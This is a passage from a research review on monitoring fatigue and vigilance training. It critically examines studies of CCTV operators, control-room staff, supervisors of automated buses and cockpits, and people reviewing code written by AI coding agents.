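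The reason would also have to be true, or at least believable. A student in a psychology laboratory knows that no patient will die if a line on the screen goes unreported, whatever story the researchers tell. Working operators would make better participants, but most already know roughly why their job exists, as the wartime radar crews did. In a real control room, researchers might learn more by testing whether a reminder halfway through a shift helps operators who know the reason but have stopped thinking about it.

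## Do experienced watchers hold up better, and what do they miss?

Working operators already have much of what purpose-focused training is meant to provide. They have learned on the job what faults or crimes look like, and most know why someone has to watch for them. If this knowledge protects against monitoring fatigue, experienced watchers should detect more than beginners, their performance should decline less, and they should finish less tired.

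Researchers have mostly compared experienced and inexperienced operators on detection, often in camera surveillance. Some experienced operators hold up better, but time in a control room doesn't guarantee it. Experience also seems to do little to stop operators from missing something unexpected.

### Specialists, generalists and students

Donald, Donald and Thatcher (2015), in *Work exposure and vigilance decrements in closed circuit television surveillance*, showed 42 full-time CCTV operators a 90-minute video from a diamond processing plant, where employees swept up spillage, hosed floors and inspected machines. The operators were asked to report four kinds of behaviour that often accompany theft. An employee might pick something up, kick it, flick it away with a broom, or step on it and swivel the foot to press it into the sole of the shoe. Actors performed some of these actions because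 there was too little good footage of real ones.

The video contained 18 targets, all visible on screen. When Fiona Donald tried out the clips beforehand, most viewers missed objects flicked with a finger even after a replay, so she left those out. The targets were rare and sometimes hard to spot, but they weren't as vaguely defined as "anything odd".

The operators reported 55% of the targets, and their detection rate did not fall reliably over the 90 minutes. But results varied widely between operators, so Donald and colleagues added 31 students who had never done surveillance and divided the operators into 29 specialists and 13 generalists.

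This division reflected the kind of surveillance each operator's employer carried out, not the operator's ability. Specialists worked in dedicated CCTV surveillance, while generalists were control-room operators whose work included surveillance. All but one of the specialists had been trained in surveillance skills, compared with 8 of the 13 generalists. The others had only learned on the job or been shown how to work the system.

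The table gives the average number of targets and false alarms that each person reported in each half hour.

| Group | Targets, 0–30 min | Targets, 30–60 min | Targets, 60–90 min | False alarms, 0–30 min | False alarms, 30–60 min | False alarms, 60–90 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 3.1 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Generalists | 3.5 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 10.0 | 5.8 | 5.1 |
| Specialists | 3.5 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 5.2 | 3.8 | 4.5 |

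Donald and colleagues found that specialists caught 60% of the targets over the whole video, generalists 44% and students 43%. The groups started close together, but students and generalists got worse in the second half hour and did not reliably recover. Specialists held steady for the first hour and then improved.

The specialists' advantage was clearest on the difficult targets. They caught about five of these on average, compared with three and a half for the generalists and three for the students. The groups did not differ reliably on the easy ones.

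Detections rose slightly in all three groups after the first hour, but only the specialists' rise was statistically reliable. The last half hour may have been a little easier than the middle one, despite efforts to balance them. That would make the specialists' improvement less impressive, but it wouldn't explain why they outperformed the other groups.

The comparison also has a statistical weakness, because Donald and colleagues separated specialists from generalists only after seeing the operators' results, and there were only 13 generalists. Another study would need to make the same division in advance to confirm the pattern.

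### Did the specialists see more or report more?

Specialists caught more targets than students, but they also raised about twice as many false alarms, so part of their advantage may have come from being more willing to report things. On a score that combined detections with false alarms, specialists and students were almost equal, and generalists did worst.

Generalists may have become more cautious about reporting targets as the video went on. They reported fewer targets in the second half hour, but their false alarms also fell by nearly half. The score combining the two measures didn't change reliably over time in any group, though the students came close. The drop in reported targets alone may therefore exaggerate how much worse the generalists became at watching.

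The combined score doesn't measure sensitivity, however, and it can hide differences that matter to an employer. At a diamond plant, one missed theft could cost far more than several false alarms. The specialists would then be much more useful than the students, even with the same score.

### Reminders of the target

The study grew out of a doctoral project with a different aim. In *Optimal characteristics of inserted graphic objects in stimulating CCTV operator vigilance*, Donald tested whether inserting images into the video would help people notice real events. She divided the participants into three groups with similar scores on an observation test. One group watched the plain video, another also had to report inserted shapes, and the third had to report inserted pictures of the target behaviours, such as a kick.

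The pictures, which were supposed to keep people alert and remind them what they were looking for, had no reliable effect on detection. People who saw the pictures caught an average of 9.3 targets, the same as those who watched the plain video, while those who saw shapes caught 8.5.

Generalists who saw the pictures raised more false alarms than other generalists. There were only a handful of them, so this may be chance, but someone who has just seen a picture of a kick may be more likely to mistake an ordinary step for a kick.

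This result counts against the idea that watchers mainly need reminding of the target, but not against target training, because the people without pictures also knew which behaviours to report.

### Losing and regaining attention

In *Task disengagement and implications for vigilance performance in CCTV surveillance*, Donald and Donald (2014) looked for signs that people had stopped attending during the same kind of task. Most of the 73 participants alternated between being engaged and disengaged. Almost a quarter disengaged during the first 30 minutes, while a third never showed signs of disengaging.

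Specialists were the most likely to stay engaged throughout. About half (15 of 29) showed no signs of disengagement, compared with 7 of 31 students and 2 of 13 generalists. In the first half hour, 39% of students disengaged, compared with 10% of specialists.

Individual patterns of detection varied widely. One man caught 7 of the 18 targets. He caught the first two, missed the next few, caught four in a row, and then caught only one more. His group's average would show a gradual change, which did not happen in his case.

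Donald and Donald found that disengagement was associated with lower detection. This finding is less informative than it sounds because the estimates of disengagement relied partly on stretches when a person reported nothing, whether or not there was something to report. Someone who watched carefully but missed two difficult targets could therefore look disengaged. The estimates also used non-verbal signs, which are better evidence of drifting attention, but observers can't use them to tell how tired a person feels.

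In interviews after the video, none of the students spoke positively about watching it. Among operators who had seen the plain version, two thirds of the specialists were positive, compared with one in seven of the generalists. These proportions come from very few people, and a specialist could enjoy looking for thieves and still finish exhausted. So although this is one of the better studies of experience and detection, it can't show whether experience reduces monitoring fatigue.

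### Is it really the experience?

Surveillance specialists with a few years' experience could outperform beginners even if the job had taught them nothing, because they were not randomly assigned to it. Employers choose people who seem observant, those who hate the work may leave, and those who miss too much may lose their jobs.

Some evidence supports this explanation. Before watching the video, participants took a test of noticing small deviations among generic shapes and keeping track of several changing displays, which required no knowledge of diamond plants or theft. Among the 42 operators, accuracy on this test correlated at 0.51 to 0.56 with the number of targets they later detected, so general observation ability mattered a good deal. Specialists and generalists also differed on the test, so some of the gap between them may have nothing to do with their work.

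General ability is a weaker explanation for the gap between specialists and students, because the students averaged about 58% on the part of the test with changing displays, compared with about 50% for the operators as a whole. The students were also less likely to be tired, because they took the test and watched the video on separate days, while most operators did both on the same day.

But the students had less reason to care, since they were volunteers with no stake in detecting diamond theft, whereas operators may see such a task as a measure of how good they are at their job. Donald also had to exclude many operators who did not meet the study's criteria, which she describes as a key limitation. The remaining operators may have been better than typical ones.

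The generalists did surveillance for a living, yet they caught about as many targets as the students and raised three times as many false alarms. Time in front of screens alone therefore doesn't seem to be enough. Specialists may have benefited from practising the right kind of watching, from their training, or from being more observant to begin with. Donald and colleagues discuss selection, training, motivation and transfer of learning, but their comparison can't separate their effects.

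Lifeguards would be a useful comparison because they watch crowded water for a rare event whose signs they have learned in training. Sharpe, Smith and colleagues have studied vigilance in lifeguards, but their findings have not been checked, so they can't count here as evidence for or against a benefit of experience.

Researchers could separate learning from selection by testing new operators repeatedly during their first year. If operators improved on their own earlier scores, hiring couldn't explain the change. The researchers would also need the scores of people who left, since the average would rise if the weakest operators quit.

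### Examining fewer features

If experience does help, one possible reason is that experienced operators know which details to ignore. They may have learned cues, which are features they associate with particular events. For example, an electricity controller may learn that a certain pattern of failed circuit breakers goes with a certain fault. On seeing the pattern, the controller can go straight to the likely part of the network instead of checking everything.

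Learning cues would be one way for target training to make each event easier to judge, and so less tiring if watching drains attention.

In *Control Room Operators' Cue Utilization Predicts Cognitive Resource Consumption*, Sturman, Wiggins and colleagues (2019) tested this with 38 men who controlled electricity networks in Australia. The controllers first took an online test of how well they used cues. In one part, they had to find the problem in a diagram of a substation as quickly as possible. In another, they saw a diagram briefly and had to say what was wrong. The researchers used the results to divide the controllers into a group of 14 with higher cue use and a group of 24 with lower cue use.

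The controllers then did their normal work for 20 minutes near the start of a shift and again near the end. A near-infrared sensor above the right eyebrow estimated the blood oxygen level at the front of the brain. Mental work usually raises this level, so a small rise should mean that the work requires less effort.

In the earlier session, oxygenation rose by 1.1% from its resting level in the group with higher cue use and by 2.2% in the other group. In the later session, the rises were 1.0% and 2.2%. The difference between the groups remained after Sturman and colleagues adjusted for how demanding the controllers said their work was at the time.

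The eye-tracking results don't fit the proposed mechanism. Controllers who examined fewer features should have fixed their eyes on fewer points and searched a smaller area, but Sturman and colleagues found no reliable difference between the groups in how often they fixed their gaze, how widely they looked or how far their eyes jumped. Perhaps both groups looked at the same things and one understood them more easily, in which case the effort saved would come from interpretation, not from looking at less.

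An earlier experiment by the same group better supports the idea of a narrower search. Novices controlled simulated trains whose movements followed a repeating pattern. Those with higher cue use reduced their eye fixations more as the task went on. They also showed a smaller rise in brain oxygenation and performed better. Real electricity faults don't follow such a regular pattern, which may be why the controllers' eye fixations showed no such change.

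The study of controllers did not measure missed faults, so we can't tell whether a small rise in oxygenation came from working efficiently or from paying less attention. It also doesn't show that using cues makes people feel better, because the two groups rated their workload similarly and nobody asked the controllers how tired they were.

### Can people learn to use cues?

Good cue use doesn't seem to come automatically with years of service. The controllers with higher cue use averaged 16 years in electricity distribution, compared with 22 for the others, and had spent about a year less as controllers. Neither difference was statistically reliable, but there was no sign that the longest-serving people used cues best.

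This could be encouraging for training, since a good course might teach in a few days what some people don't learn in twenty years. But cue use may also be partly a general talent. In the train experiment, researchers measured cue use with a test about driving, and the scores still predicted how people handled trains. Someone who quickly notices patterns on the road may also notice them quickly in other tasks, even without training.

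Sturman and colleagues suggest that tests like theirs could identify operators who would benefit from training in cues. They did not train anyone, so the study can't show that teaching cues to the other 24 controllers would have reduced their mental load.

Stainer and colleagues tracked the eye movements of two camera operators in Dundee, who searched differently. The senior operator had about ten years' experience and had trained the junior, who had about two. In the morning and afternoon recordings, the senior operator looked at roughly half as many scenes on the single monitor as the junior did, but at night the senior looked at more. Across the sessions, the senior operator stayed on each scene about 35 seconds longer on average. With only two people, these differences could reflect personal preference rather than skill.

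### When untrained people do as well

Operators appear to have no advantage over people without training for some targets. Stainer and colleagues cite two studies, from 2004 and 2011, in which untrained observers were as good as trained CCTV operators at predicting whether events in a single video would turn violent.

The targets were very different, which may explain why this seems to conflict with the specialists' results. Most people have seen arguments and know something about how they escalate, but few have any reason to learn how an employee might hide a diamond under a shoe. A course on the signs may add little if people have already learned them from ordinary life.

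The test also left out part of the operators' job, choosing which scene to watch, because it showed them only a single video. In the control rooms that Stainer and colleagues discuss, each operator was responsible for between 27 and 520 cameras. The test may therefore have missed much of an operator's skill, such as knowing that a particular nightclub is worth watching at closing time.

Asking operators to predict violence in a video also doesn't measure how well they can keep watching for a whole shift. An operator who judges a scene no better than a beginner might still concentrate for longer, and one who judges it better might lose concentration sooner. These studies are therefore evidence against the idea that trained operators are generally better at judging trouble, but they don't show whether training slows the decline in attention.

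### Missing the unexpected

People who know what to look for may overlook other events because they are concentrating on the ones they expect. Psychologists call it inattentional blindness when someone fails to notice something unexpected but clearly visible while attending to something else. In the best-known demonstration, from 1999, people watched a video and counted passes between basketball players. When a person in a gorilla suit walked through the scene, more than half of the viewers didn't notice.

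Näsholm, Rohlfing and Sauer (2014), in *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?*, ran a similar test with security footage. They recruited infantry soldiers who monitored CCTV as part of their duties, and students and staff at a British university who had never done so. After exclusions, the sample was 84 soldiers and 87 civilians. The researchers asked each participant to imagine being responsible for the security of an outdoor area and to describe anything suspicious aloud, as if to a colleague on the ground.

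In the video, a woman arrived in an alleyway with a bicycle, three other people joined her, and they began to push one another. During what looked like a drug deal, one of them stole the bicycle. Meanwhile, another woman appeared at the back of the scene for nine seconds and looked straight into the camera. She left a parcel on the ground in one version, and in the other she was dressed as a pirate, with an eye patch and a parrot on her shoulder.

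Afterwards, 66% of the participants failed to report and correctly describe the woman at the back. 55% missed the woman who left the parcel, which was more relevant to a security task, and 79% missed the pirate. When Näsholm and colleagues asked another 20 people to look for her, all of them found her. Her image was clear enough to see, so participants missed her because of where their attention was or what they expected.

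| Unexpected person | Soldiers who missed her | Civilians who missed her |
|---|---|---|
| Woman with parcel | 61% | 50% |
| Pirate | 76% | 81% |

The small differences between soldiers and civilians were not reliable. Soldiers with more than ten years' monitoring experience did not do reliably better than other soldiers either.

Some of the people counted as missing the woman had noticed a figure but got the details wrong, including one who remembered a man with a saxophone. When the researchers counted any mention of someone in the background as noticing her, the share of people who missed her fell to 39%. A security guard who made this kind of error would still fail to warn anyone about the parcel, but that is a different problem from not noticing the person at all.

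Forgetting probably doesn't explain the results, because participants' live descriptions showed more misses than the questionnaire, with 80% failing to describe the woman correctly as they watched. But talking about the fight and the theft may have left them little time to mention her. When the researchers used the looser definition of a mention, the live descriptions showed no reliable difference between the parcel and the pirate, so the effect of relevance depended partly on how they counted mentions.

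People may also have noticed the parcel more often because the woman had to bend down to leave it, while the pirate just stood still. Näsholm and colleagues doubt that this extra movement explains the whole difference, because in the basketball experiment a gorilla that stopped to thump its chest was only slightly easier to notice than one that walked through.

### A late event after a quiet watch

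Half of the participants watched a video lasting less than two minutes. The others watched one lasting almost 43 minutes, most of which showed an alleyway with an occasional pedestrian. The video's length made no reliable difference to whether people noticed the woman. Among those who saw the parcel version, 52% missed her in the long video and 58% in the short one.

This is weak evidence that attention holds up over time. Each person had only one chance to notice the woman, just after a fight had started. Näsholm and colleagues suggest that people may have let their attention drift during the quiet part and then concentrated again when the fight began. The experiment therefore measured how people divided their attention during an incident and could have missed a decline in the half hour before.

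The study is also a limited test of experience. The soldiers averaged five years' monitoring experience, but Näsholm and colleagues estimate that this amounted to only about 250 hours of watching, which a full-time operator could reach in a couple of months. Their experience was also with military footage, and what they learned from it may not have carried over to footage of a British alleyway.

Other studies suggest that the right kind of experience can help a little. Näsholm and colleagues describe one in which experienced basketball players were more likely than beginners to notice the gorilla. In another, researchers added an image of a gorilla to chest scans that people were searching for lung nodules. All of the untrained searchers and 83% of the experienced radiologists missed it. The radiologists did better, but a hospital still couldn't count on them to notice something they weren't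 looking for.

These experiments show that people can miss an obvious event while attending to another, but they don't show that training creates the problem. Näsholm's participants were told to report anything suspicious, and more than half still missed the parcel. A specific list of things to watch for might have made them miss more, or it might have helped if it included parcels.

Researchers could test this by training one group to recognise bicycle theft and having another spend the same time watching general security footage. Both groups would then watch a theft during which someone leaves a parcel in the background. If the group trained on theft missed the parcel more often, an employer would have to weigh that drawback of target training against any extra thefts the training helped people catch.

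## Does training help people who supervise automated systems?

People who supervise automation watch a machine that usually works correctly. A shuttle operator who checks the bus at every junction will find that they rarely need to intervene. Training has to keep operators checking anyway, and teach them where a check is most likely to matter.

Extra practice with a machine doesn't seem to help people catch more of its failures. Letting trainees experience failures works better, but perhaps only for the kinds they experienced. Researchers have rarely measured fatigue in these experiments, so there is very little evidence on whether training relieves it.

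### What changes when a machine does the work

In most vigilance experiments, people watch for one kind of event, such as a clock hand skipping a step, but automation can fail in many ways. The alarm system in a chemical plant may stay silent when a pump breaks, or it may report a broken pump when the actual problem is a leaking pipe. Researchers call it an omission error when someone fails to act because the system gave no warning, and a commission error when someone follows the system's wrong advice.

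To avoid omission errors, the supervisor has to inspect the plant while everything seems fine, and to avoid commission errors they have to doubt an answer that has just appeared on the screen, perhaps when a quick repair seems urgent. Wrong advice may be more dangerous than no advice. In a process-control simulation, people who had come to rely on a decision aid became slower and somewhat less accurate when it stopped working, but their accuracy fell much further when it gave a wrong answer.

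How often people check also depends on how much they trust the machine. Calvert, Parkin and colleagues (2019), in *Potential challenges facing persons-in-charge of automated buses*, reviewed the research before a British bus trial. Frequent false alerts can destroy an operator's confidence in a system, while very rare alerts can make the operator overconfident. Some people also start paying more attention to the alerts than to the road.

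An operator's growing trust can cancel out improvements in the machine. Suppose an automated bus mishandles one junction in 1,000 and its operator is watching properly at 90% of junctions. The bus then makes an unwatched mistake once in 10,000 junctions. If engineers halve its error rate, but the operator trusts it more and watches properly at only half of the junctions, unwatched mistakes rise to one in 4,000 junctions.

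These figures are invented, and checking a better machine somewhat less often is not in itself complacency.

Results from classic vigilance experiments may not carry over to supervising automated systems. Cabrall, Happee and de Winter (2016), in *From Mackworth's clock to the open road*, listed 18 features of the classic experiments, such as rare signals and a long session, and looked for them in 69 tasks from research on driver vigilance. Tasks that were part of normal driving had only 36% of the features on average, and the publications left another 46% unspecified. The publications described what the driver had to detect for only 59% of these driving tasks. For the rest, the target may have been unclear to the driver, or the researchers may not have reported it.

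### Missing the failures of a reliable machine

In *Monitoring Performance and Mental Workload in an Automated System*, Singh, Singh and Saha (2007) gave 80 volunteers three tasks in a simulated cockpit. The volunteers did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand, and they supervised software that monitored the engine gauges and dealt with malfunctions. If the software failed to detect a malfunction, the volunteer had ten seconds to notice it and press a key.

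For half of the volunteers, the software caught 87.5% of malfunctions throughout the hour. For the others, its success rate switched between 87.5% and 56.25% every ten minutes. The volunteers had practised with the automation beforehand for 30 or 60 minutes. The table gives the share of automation failures that each group caught.

| Practice with the automation | Constant reliability | Variable reliability |
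|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 39.2% | 59.0% |
| 60 minutes | 42.5% | 59.2% |

People who worked with the consistently reliable software missed more than half of its failures. Their detection rate also fell by 23% to 40% over the hour, compared with 4% to 5% when reliability varied. Singh and colleagues attribute the difference to complacency, since people had less reason to rely on software whose reliability kept changing.

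However, the comparison is flawed because the people with variable software had more than twice as many failures to find. Their software missed an average of 28% of malfunctions, while the constant software missed 12.5%. Frequent targets are easier to keep catching, regardless of what people think of the machine. The people with variable software also raised more false alarms, so they may have been more willing to press the key.

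The instructions may have lowered everyone's score. Singh and colleagues told the volunteers to pay attention only to the tracking and fuel tasks, but also warned them that the software was imperfect and that they had to catch what it missed. A volunteer who took the first instruction literally would have ignored the gauges.

People might also have missed failures because the gauges were at the edge of the screen. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997) tested this in *Automation-induced monitoring inefficiency* by moving the automated task to the centre. They reported that people monitored it no better there, so people can evidently look towards a gauge without checking it.

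### How tiring is it to supervise a machine?

We can't tell how supervisors feel from the failures they miss. In the simulated automated driving described earlier, detection declined and people found the work distressing, but supervision doesn't always have both effects.

Students supervised four simulated drones for two hours, accepting or correcting the answer that software suggested for each image the drones sent back. They rated their workload at only about 36 out of 100, and they finished far less engaged than they had started but no more distressed. On the harder of the two image tasks, telling enemy tanks from friendly ones, their accuracy fell for part of the session and recovered in the last 15 minutes, when they could see the drones nearing the end of their routes.

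As time went on, the students agreed with the software less often on the tank images, even when it was right 87% of the time. Losing engagement therefore didn't make them more dependent on the automation, though we might expect tired people to let the software decide. They may have begun to ignore its suggestions because evaluating them was one more thing to do. All of the students had about an hour of training beforehand and still lost engagement. Without an untrained group, we can't tell whether the training reduced the loss.

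People's beliefs about their role may matter as much as what the machine does. In *Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving* (Figalová, Bieg and colleagues, 2023), 23 drivers went round a test track almost continuously during three 17-minute rides in a prototype car. On one ride they drove. On another the car drove, and they had to supervise it constantly and step in if it failed. On the remaining ride the car also drove, but they had been told it would ask them in advance if it needed help.

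Drivers rated their workload 11 points lower when they expected a request than when they had to supervise constantly, and 14 points lower than when they drove. Workload did not reliably differ between constant supervision and driving. Drivers were also sleepier when they expected a request than when they drove, by 0.8 points on the nine-point scale used on the Linköping shuttles, and their brain activity also suggested this. Figalová and colleagues write in their summary that drivers were sleepier when expecting a request than in both other conditions, but they report a reliable difference in sleepiness ratings only in the comparison with driving.

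This is relevant to what a course should teach about a machine's abilities. An operator who learns that the bus will always ask for help may relax, do less work and get sleepier. That might be harmless if the bus does always ask, but it would be dangerous if the bus can fail without asking. Figalová and colleagues studied short rides with drivers who had never used an automated car before, and did not test whether anyone missed a fault.

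### More practice with the same machine

The easiest way to train operators is to give them more time with the automation. In the cockpit experiment, people with 60 minutes of practice caught 50.8% of the software's failures and those with 30 minutes caught 49.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Based on the test statistics, the true effect of the extra half hour could be anything from a loss of about 8 percentage points to a gain of about 11, so a modest benefit remains possible.

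The longer practice did make people faster at responding to failures. They also seem to have managed the fuel better, although the statistic Singh and colleagues give falls just short of the usual threshold for significance. Practice apparently helped people do the tasks, including reacting to a failure once they had noticed it, without helping them notice more failures.

A plausible reason for this is that someone who practises with software that is usually right mostly learns that it is usually right. They may get better at recognising a failure on the gauges but also see less reason to look. The experiment can't separate these effects, because it varied how long people practised and not what they learned.

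More practice at doing the tasks by hand may not reduce complacency either. Singh and colleagues cite an experiment by Sharma and Singh in which it had no effect.

The cockpit volunteers rated their workload before and after the test. Mental demand fell from 79 to 73 out of 100, effort from 74 to 67 and frustration from 32 to 22. Singh and colleagues conclude that automation reduces workload, but nobody did the test without automation, so people may have been getting used to the test. The reported ratings also combine people with short and long practice, so they don't show whether the extra half hour made the work easier. They don't measure tiredness either.

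*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of this research, concludes that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice cannot overcome it. Complacency usually occurs while people are also doing other tasks by hand, as in the cockpit. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on a decision aid instead of checking, leads to both omission and commission errors. According to the review, neither training nor instructions can prevent it.

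### Experiencing a failure

That conclusion may be too broad, because the content of the training matters. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, studied 24 people who ran a simulated process plant with help from a system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some experienced faults for which the system raised no alarm, while the others only heard that such failures might happen.

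Trainees who had experienced missed alarms later became less complacent about the alarms and made fewer omission errors. Everyone knew that the system could fail, so that knowledge alone can't explain the difference. Seeing the alarm miss a real fault seems to have helped trainees in a way that a warning did not.

The experience didn't make the trainees more careful in general. They were just as complacent about the system's diagnoses as the people who had only heard a warning, and made as many commission errors. They had learned that the system could miss a fault, but apparently not to doubt its diagnosis when it found one.

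Szalma found that watchers benefit most when they practise the kind of judgement they will later have to make. A course for shuttle operators might therefore have to include each broad type of failure, such as a cyclist the sensors miss, an emergency stop for a falling leaf and a shuttle that takes a bend too wide. An operator who has only experienced unnecessary braking may have learned nothing about spotting a cyclist the sensors miss.

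The experiment had only 24 participants, so it could have missed a smaller effect on commission errors. It also looked at how people check and what they get wrong, so it is not evidence about fatigue. The trainees who checked more had more to do, which could have tired them or kept them engaged.

Training can also lead operators to overestimate how often automation fails. If an instructor produces five failures in a morning, operators may expect the same on the road and then slowly learn that failures are rare. By the time a real one occurs, months later, the effect of the training may have worn off. A test given soon after training can't rule this out.

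### Six bus drivers in Didcot

In real work, operators have months to get used to a machine. In the MultiCAV trial of 2023, six bus drivers supervised a self-driving electric minibus with passengers on board. They spent five weeks on a 12-minute circuit of a business park, where the speed limit was 20 miles an hour. After a break of about two months, they spent seven weeks on a 40-minute round trip to Didcot's railway station, part of it at up to 40 miles an hour.

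Flower and colleagues report that the training took less than two days. The drivers first spent a few hours on an old airfield, getting used to the bus away from traffic. They then spent a morning in a classroom, and the six of them shared four hours on the business-park route. The trainers put the airfield before the classroom because they thought explanations would mean more to people who had already felt the bus drive itself.

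In the classroom, the drivers learned how the sensors worked, how to switch the automation on and off, and how to respond to hazards. They also learned what the bus would and wouldn't do, and how it would behave at different kinds of junction and crossing. This was a form of target training, since a driver who knows how the bus normally approaches a crossing can tell when something is wrong. The trainers' main rule was that drivers should take control whenever they were in doubt. There was no formal test, but each driver had to complete at least two loops of the route.

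When Flower and colleagues interviewed the drivers towards the end of each service, all six said supervising the bus was not boring. They reported no difficulty concentrating and said they were less tired than after a normal bus shift.

The drivers gave reasons other than the course for feeling less tired. They mentioned shorter stints, not having to steer or work the pedals, fewer passengers, no cash to handle and, on the business park, the low speed limit. Two drivers shared each day's work and usually swapped after two hours, whereas on ordinary buses they were used to driving for four.

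The drivers also had to act often, unlike people keeping a long watch for rare events. On the business-park route, three of the drivers said they took control two to four times per circuit, not counting the places where they always had to. A circuit started every 15 minutes, so this was roughly once every four to eight minutes. They also had icons to press at crossings, passengers to look after and a colleague to talk to. Flower and colleagues suggest that the bus's limitations may have helped the drivers perform better than they would have in a perfect one.

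Novelty probably helped as well. The company had picked the drivers from applicants with good records and a positive attitude, and they were proud to be the first to do the job. They wanted the trial to continue, which may have made them reluctant to complain. No untrained drivers took part, so we can't tell what the training contributed, even if the drivers' reports of feeling fresh were accurate.

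### What the drivers learned on the road

The interviews are more useful as a record of how supervisors learn about a machine. At first, several drivers were nervous or frightened and took control for every small reason. They found the work so intensive that they cut their stints from two hours to one, but went back to two within four days.

The drivers relaxed as the trial went on, which is some of its most suggestive evidence that knowing the machine makes supervising it less tiring. As they learned how the bus behaved, they could stop treating every odd movement as a possible emergency. But engineers were also improving the bus during the trial, and people tend to become less nervous as they get used to a new job, so the drivers might have relaxed just as quickly without a course.

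Some of what they learned was specific to one place. One driver knew that the bus braked harshly near the entrance to an old power station, so he often took over before it got there. Another had seen the bus creep forward at a T-junction on the first day, and he was still nervous at that junction when the interviewers spoke to him again months later. We would hope that experiencing a failure in training creates this kind of lasting caution about a particular place, but one driver's nervousness is weak evidence that it does.

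The drivers worried a good deal about the bus's position in the road, which the course had not covered. The bus passed closer to the kerb than they would have, or swung wider on left turns. Flower and colleagues recommend covering this in future training. They also suggest having technical experts on board for a while after the course, because the drivers found it helpful to ask about the bus's behaviour as it happened.

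As the drivers gained experience, they waited longer before taking over from the bus. On one trip during the station service, the bus mounted the kerb at a roundabout, and the driver didn't take over immediately because it usually corrected itself. He may have been using what he had learned or may have become complacent. Interviews can't settle which, since a complacent driver would probably give the same explanation.

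The drivers also disagreed about responsibility. Some thought it was entirely theirs, while another thought the automation shared it. Explaining why monitoring matters may have less effect on operators who believe the machine shares the responsibility. Flower and colleagues want future courses to make clearer who is responsible.

Neither service had a safety incident or a near miss, but 12 weeks with one bus is too short to show much about rare failures. Nobody measured how quickly the drivers took control or where they were looking. On the Linköping shuttles, feeling alert did not prevent gaps in checking.

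Flower and colleagues suggest that longer stints may be possible where the surroundings are similarly stimulating, partly because no driver reported trouble concentrating. An employer would need better evidence before lengthening stints, because people often don't notice their own lapses and a bus that needed less help would make the work more monotonous.

Before the trial, Calvert and colleagues expected attention to be the main difficulty. They cite the conclusion, drawn from a simulator study of 25 professional bus drivers, that an ordinary driving licence should not automatically cover automated vehicles. The trainer in Didcot found the job easier to teach than the earlier research implied. Experienced drivers can already recognise a dangerous situation on the road, so a short course only has to add what is specific to the bus. People without that background might need much more training.

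### Reviewing the work of AI agents

An AI agent is a program that takes a goal, such as adding a feature to software, and carries out the steps itself. A person then has to decide whether the result is right. Unlike a shuttle operator, this reviewer can stop and think for ten minutes. But it is much less clear what the reviewer should watch for, because there is no complete list of the ways software can be wrong.

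For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI about times when they had accepted its work without much thought. Many had done so deliberately, because the task didn't matter much or they were in a hurry. One user stopped checking once the AI seemed to be doing a good job. Another became careful again after it cited an article that did not exist.

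Dissanayake and colleagues then ran an experiment with 36 people who could program in Python. Each participant used a coding agent for six short tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct program, one with a visible fault and one with a hidden fault. A set of automatic checks detected the visible fault but not the hidden one, which participants could find only by reading the code, thinking about the requirements or writing their own tests.

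In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's version ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

Participants fixed 28% of the hidden faults in the first round, even though they had been warned that the automatic checks covered only basic functions and didn't guarantee a correct program. After seeing how their three programs had actually done, they fixed 51% in the second round.

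| What participants did with a hidden fault | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Checked beyond the automatic checks | 92% | 91% |
| Checked something relevant to the task | 50% | 63% |
| Produced evidence of the fault | 42% | 57% |
| Recognised the fault | 31% | 54% |
| Fixed it, by any route | 28% | 51% |

Almost everyone did some extra checking in both rounds, but the quality of the checking improved, especially how people interpreted the results. In the first round, participants produced evidence of the fault in 15 tasks but failed to recognise it in four of them. In the second round, this happened in only one task out of 20.

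As with the alarm system, warning participants had little visible effect compared with the improvement after they experienced failure. One participant said that after failing a task they had thought was fine, they suspected a trap and felt they needed to check more thoroughly in the second round. But everyone saw their results after the first round, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from seeing them and how much from practice on three more tasks. Also, the main measure counts faults fixed, so it doesn't show whether people became more suspicious of correct programs.

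Participants' confidence was no guide to whether they were right. They rated their confidence four or five out of five in 79% of the tasks where they had missed the hidden fault, and seeing their results made no reliable difference to their confidence in the second round. A reviewer's assurance that a program looks fine is therefore weak evidence, as is a bus driver's assurance that he never loses concentration.

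Programming knowledge seemed to matter more than familiarity with AI agents. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, while people who had used agents more did no better. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and the study could not randomly assign Python skill. Still, the pattern fits the idea that reviewers need to know what a fault looks like, and that using agents doesn't teach them this.

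The effect of a failure may also wear off quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came immediately after a visible one, but only one of 11 when the agent had produced a correct program in between. Those 11 came from just six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. If it holds up, a failure experienced in training may do little for a reviewer who then sees the agent succeed fifty times in a row.

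Two thirds of the programs in the experiment were faulty, a much higher share than real reviewers would normally see. The experiment therefore did not test how well people watch for rare faults, and participants may have been unusually suspicious by the second round. Some also said they had put in less effort because nothing important depended on the result.

Participants rated their workload after each task but were not asked how tired they were. Dissanayake and colleagues cite research by Fan and colleagues that links repeated checking of AI-written code to fatigue. Training could reduce that burden if it taught reviewers to replace several vague tests with one good one. But participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Training that makes reviewers more effective could therefore also make their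 days longer and more tiring.

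## What should a training programme contain, and how can it be tested?

Researchers have mostly studied one part of training at a time, such as feedback, a goal or the experience of a failure. An employer has to combine these parts into a programme, and there is more guidance than evidence on how to do that. Some of the most detailed guidance comes from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group. It is for test drivers, who sit in self-driving cars during development and take over when something goes wrong. AVSC (2019) recommends classroom teaching, then practice on a closed course, then supervised driving on public roads, with tests along the way.

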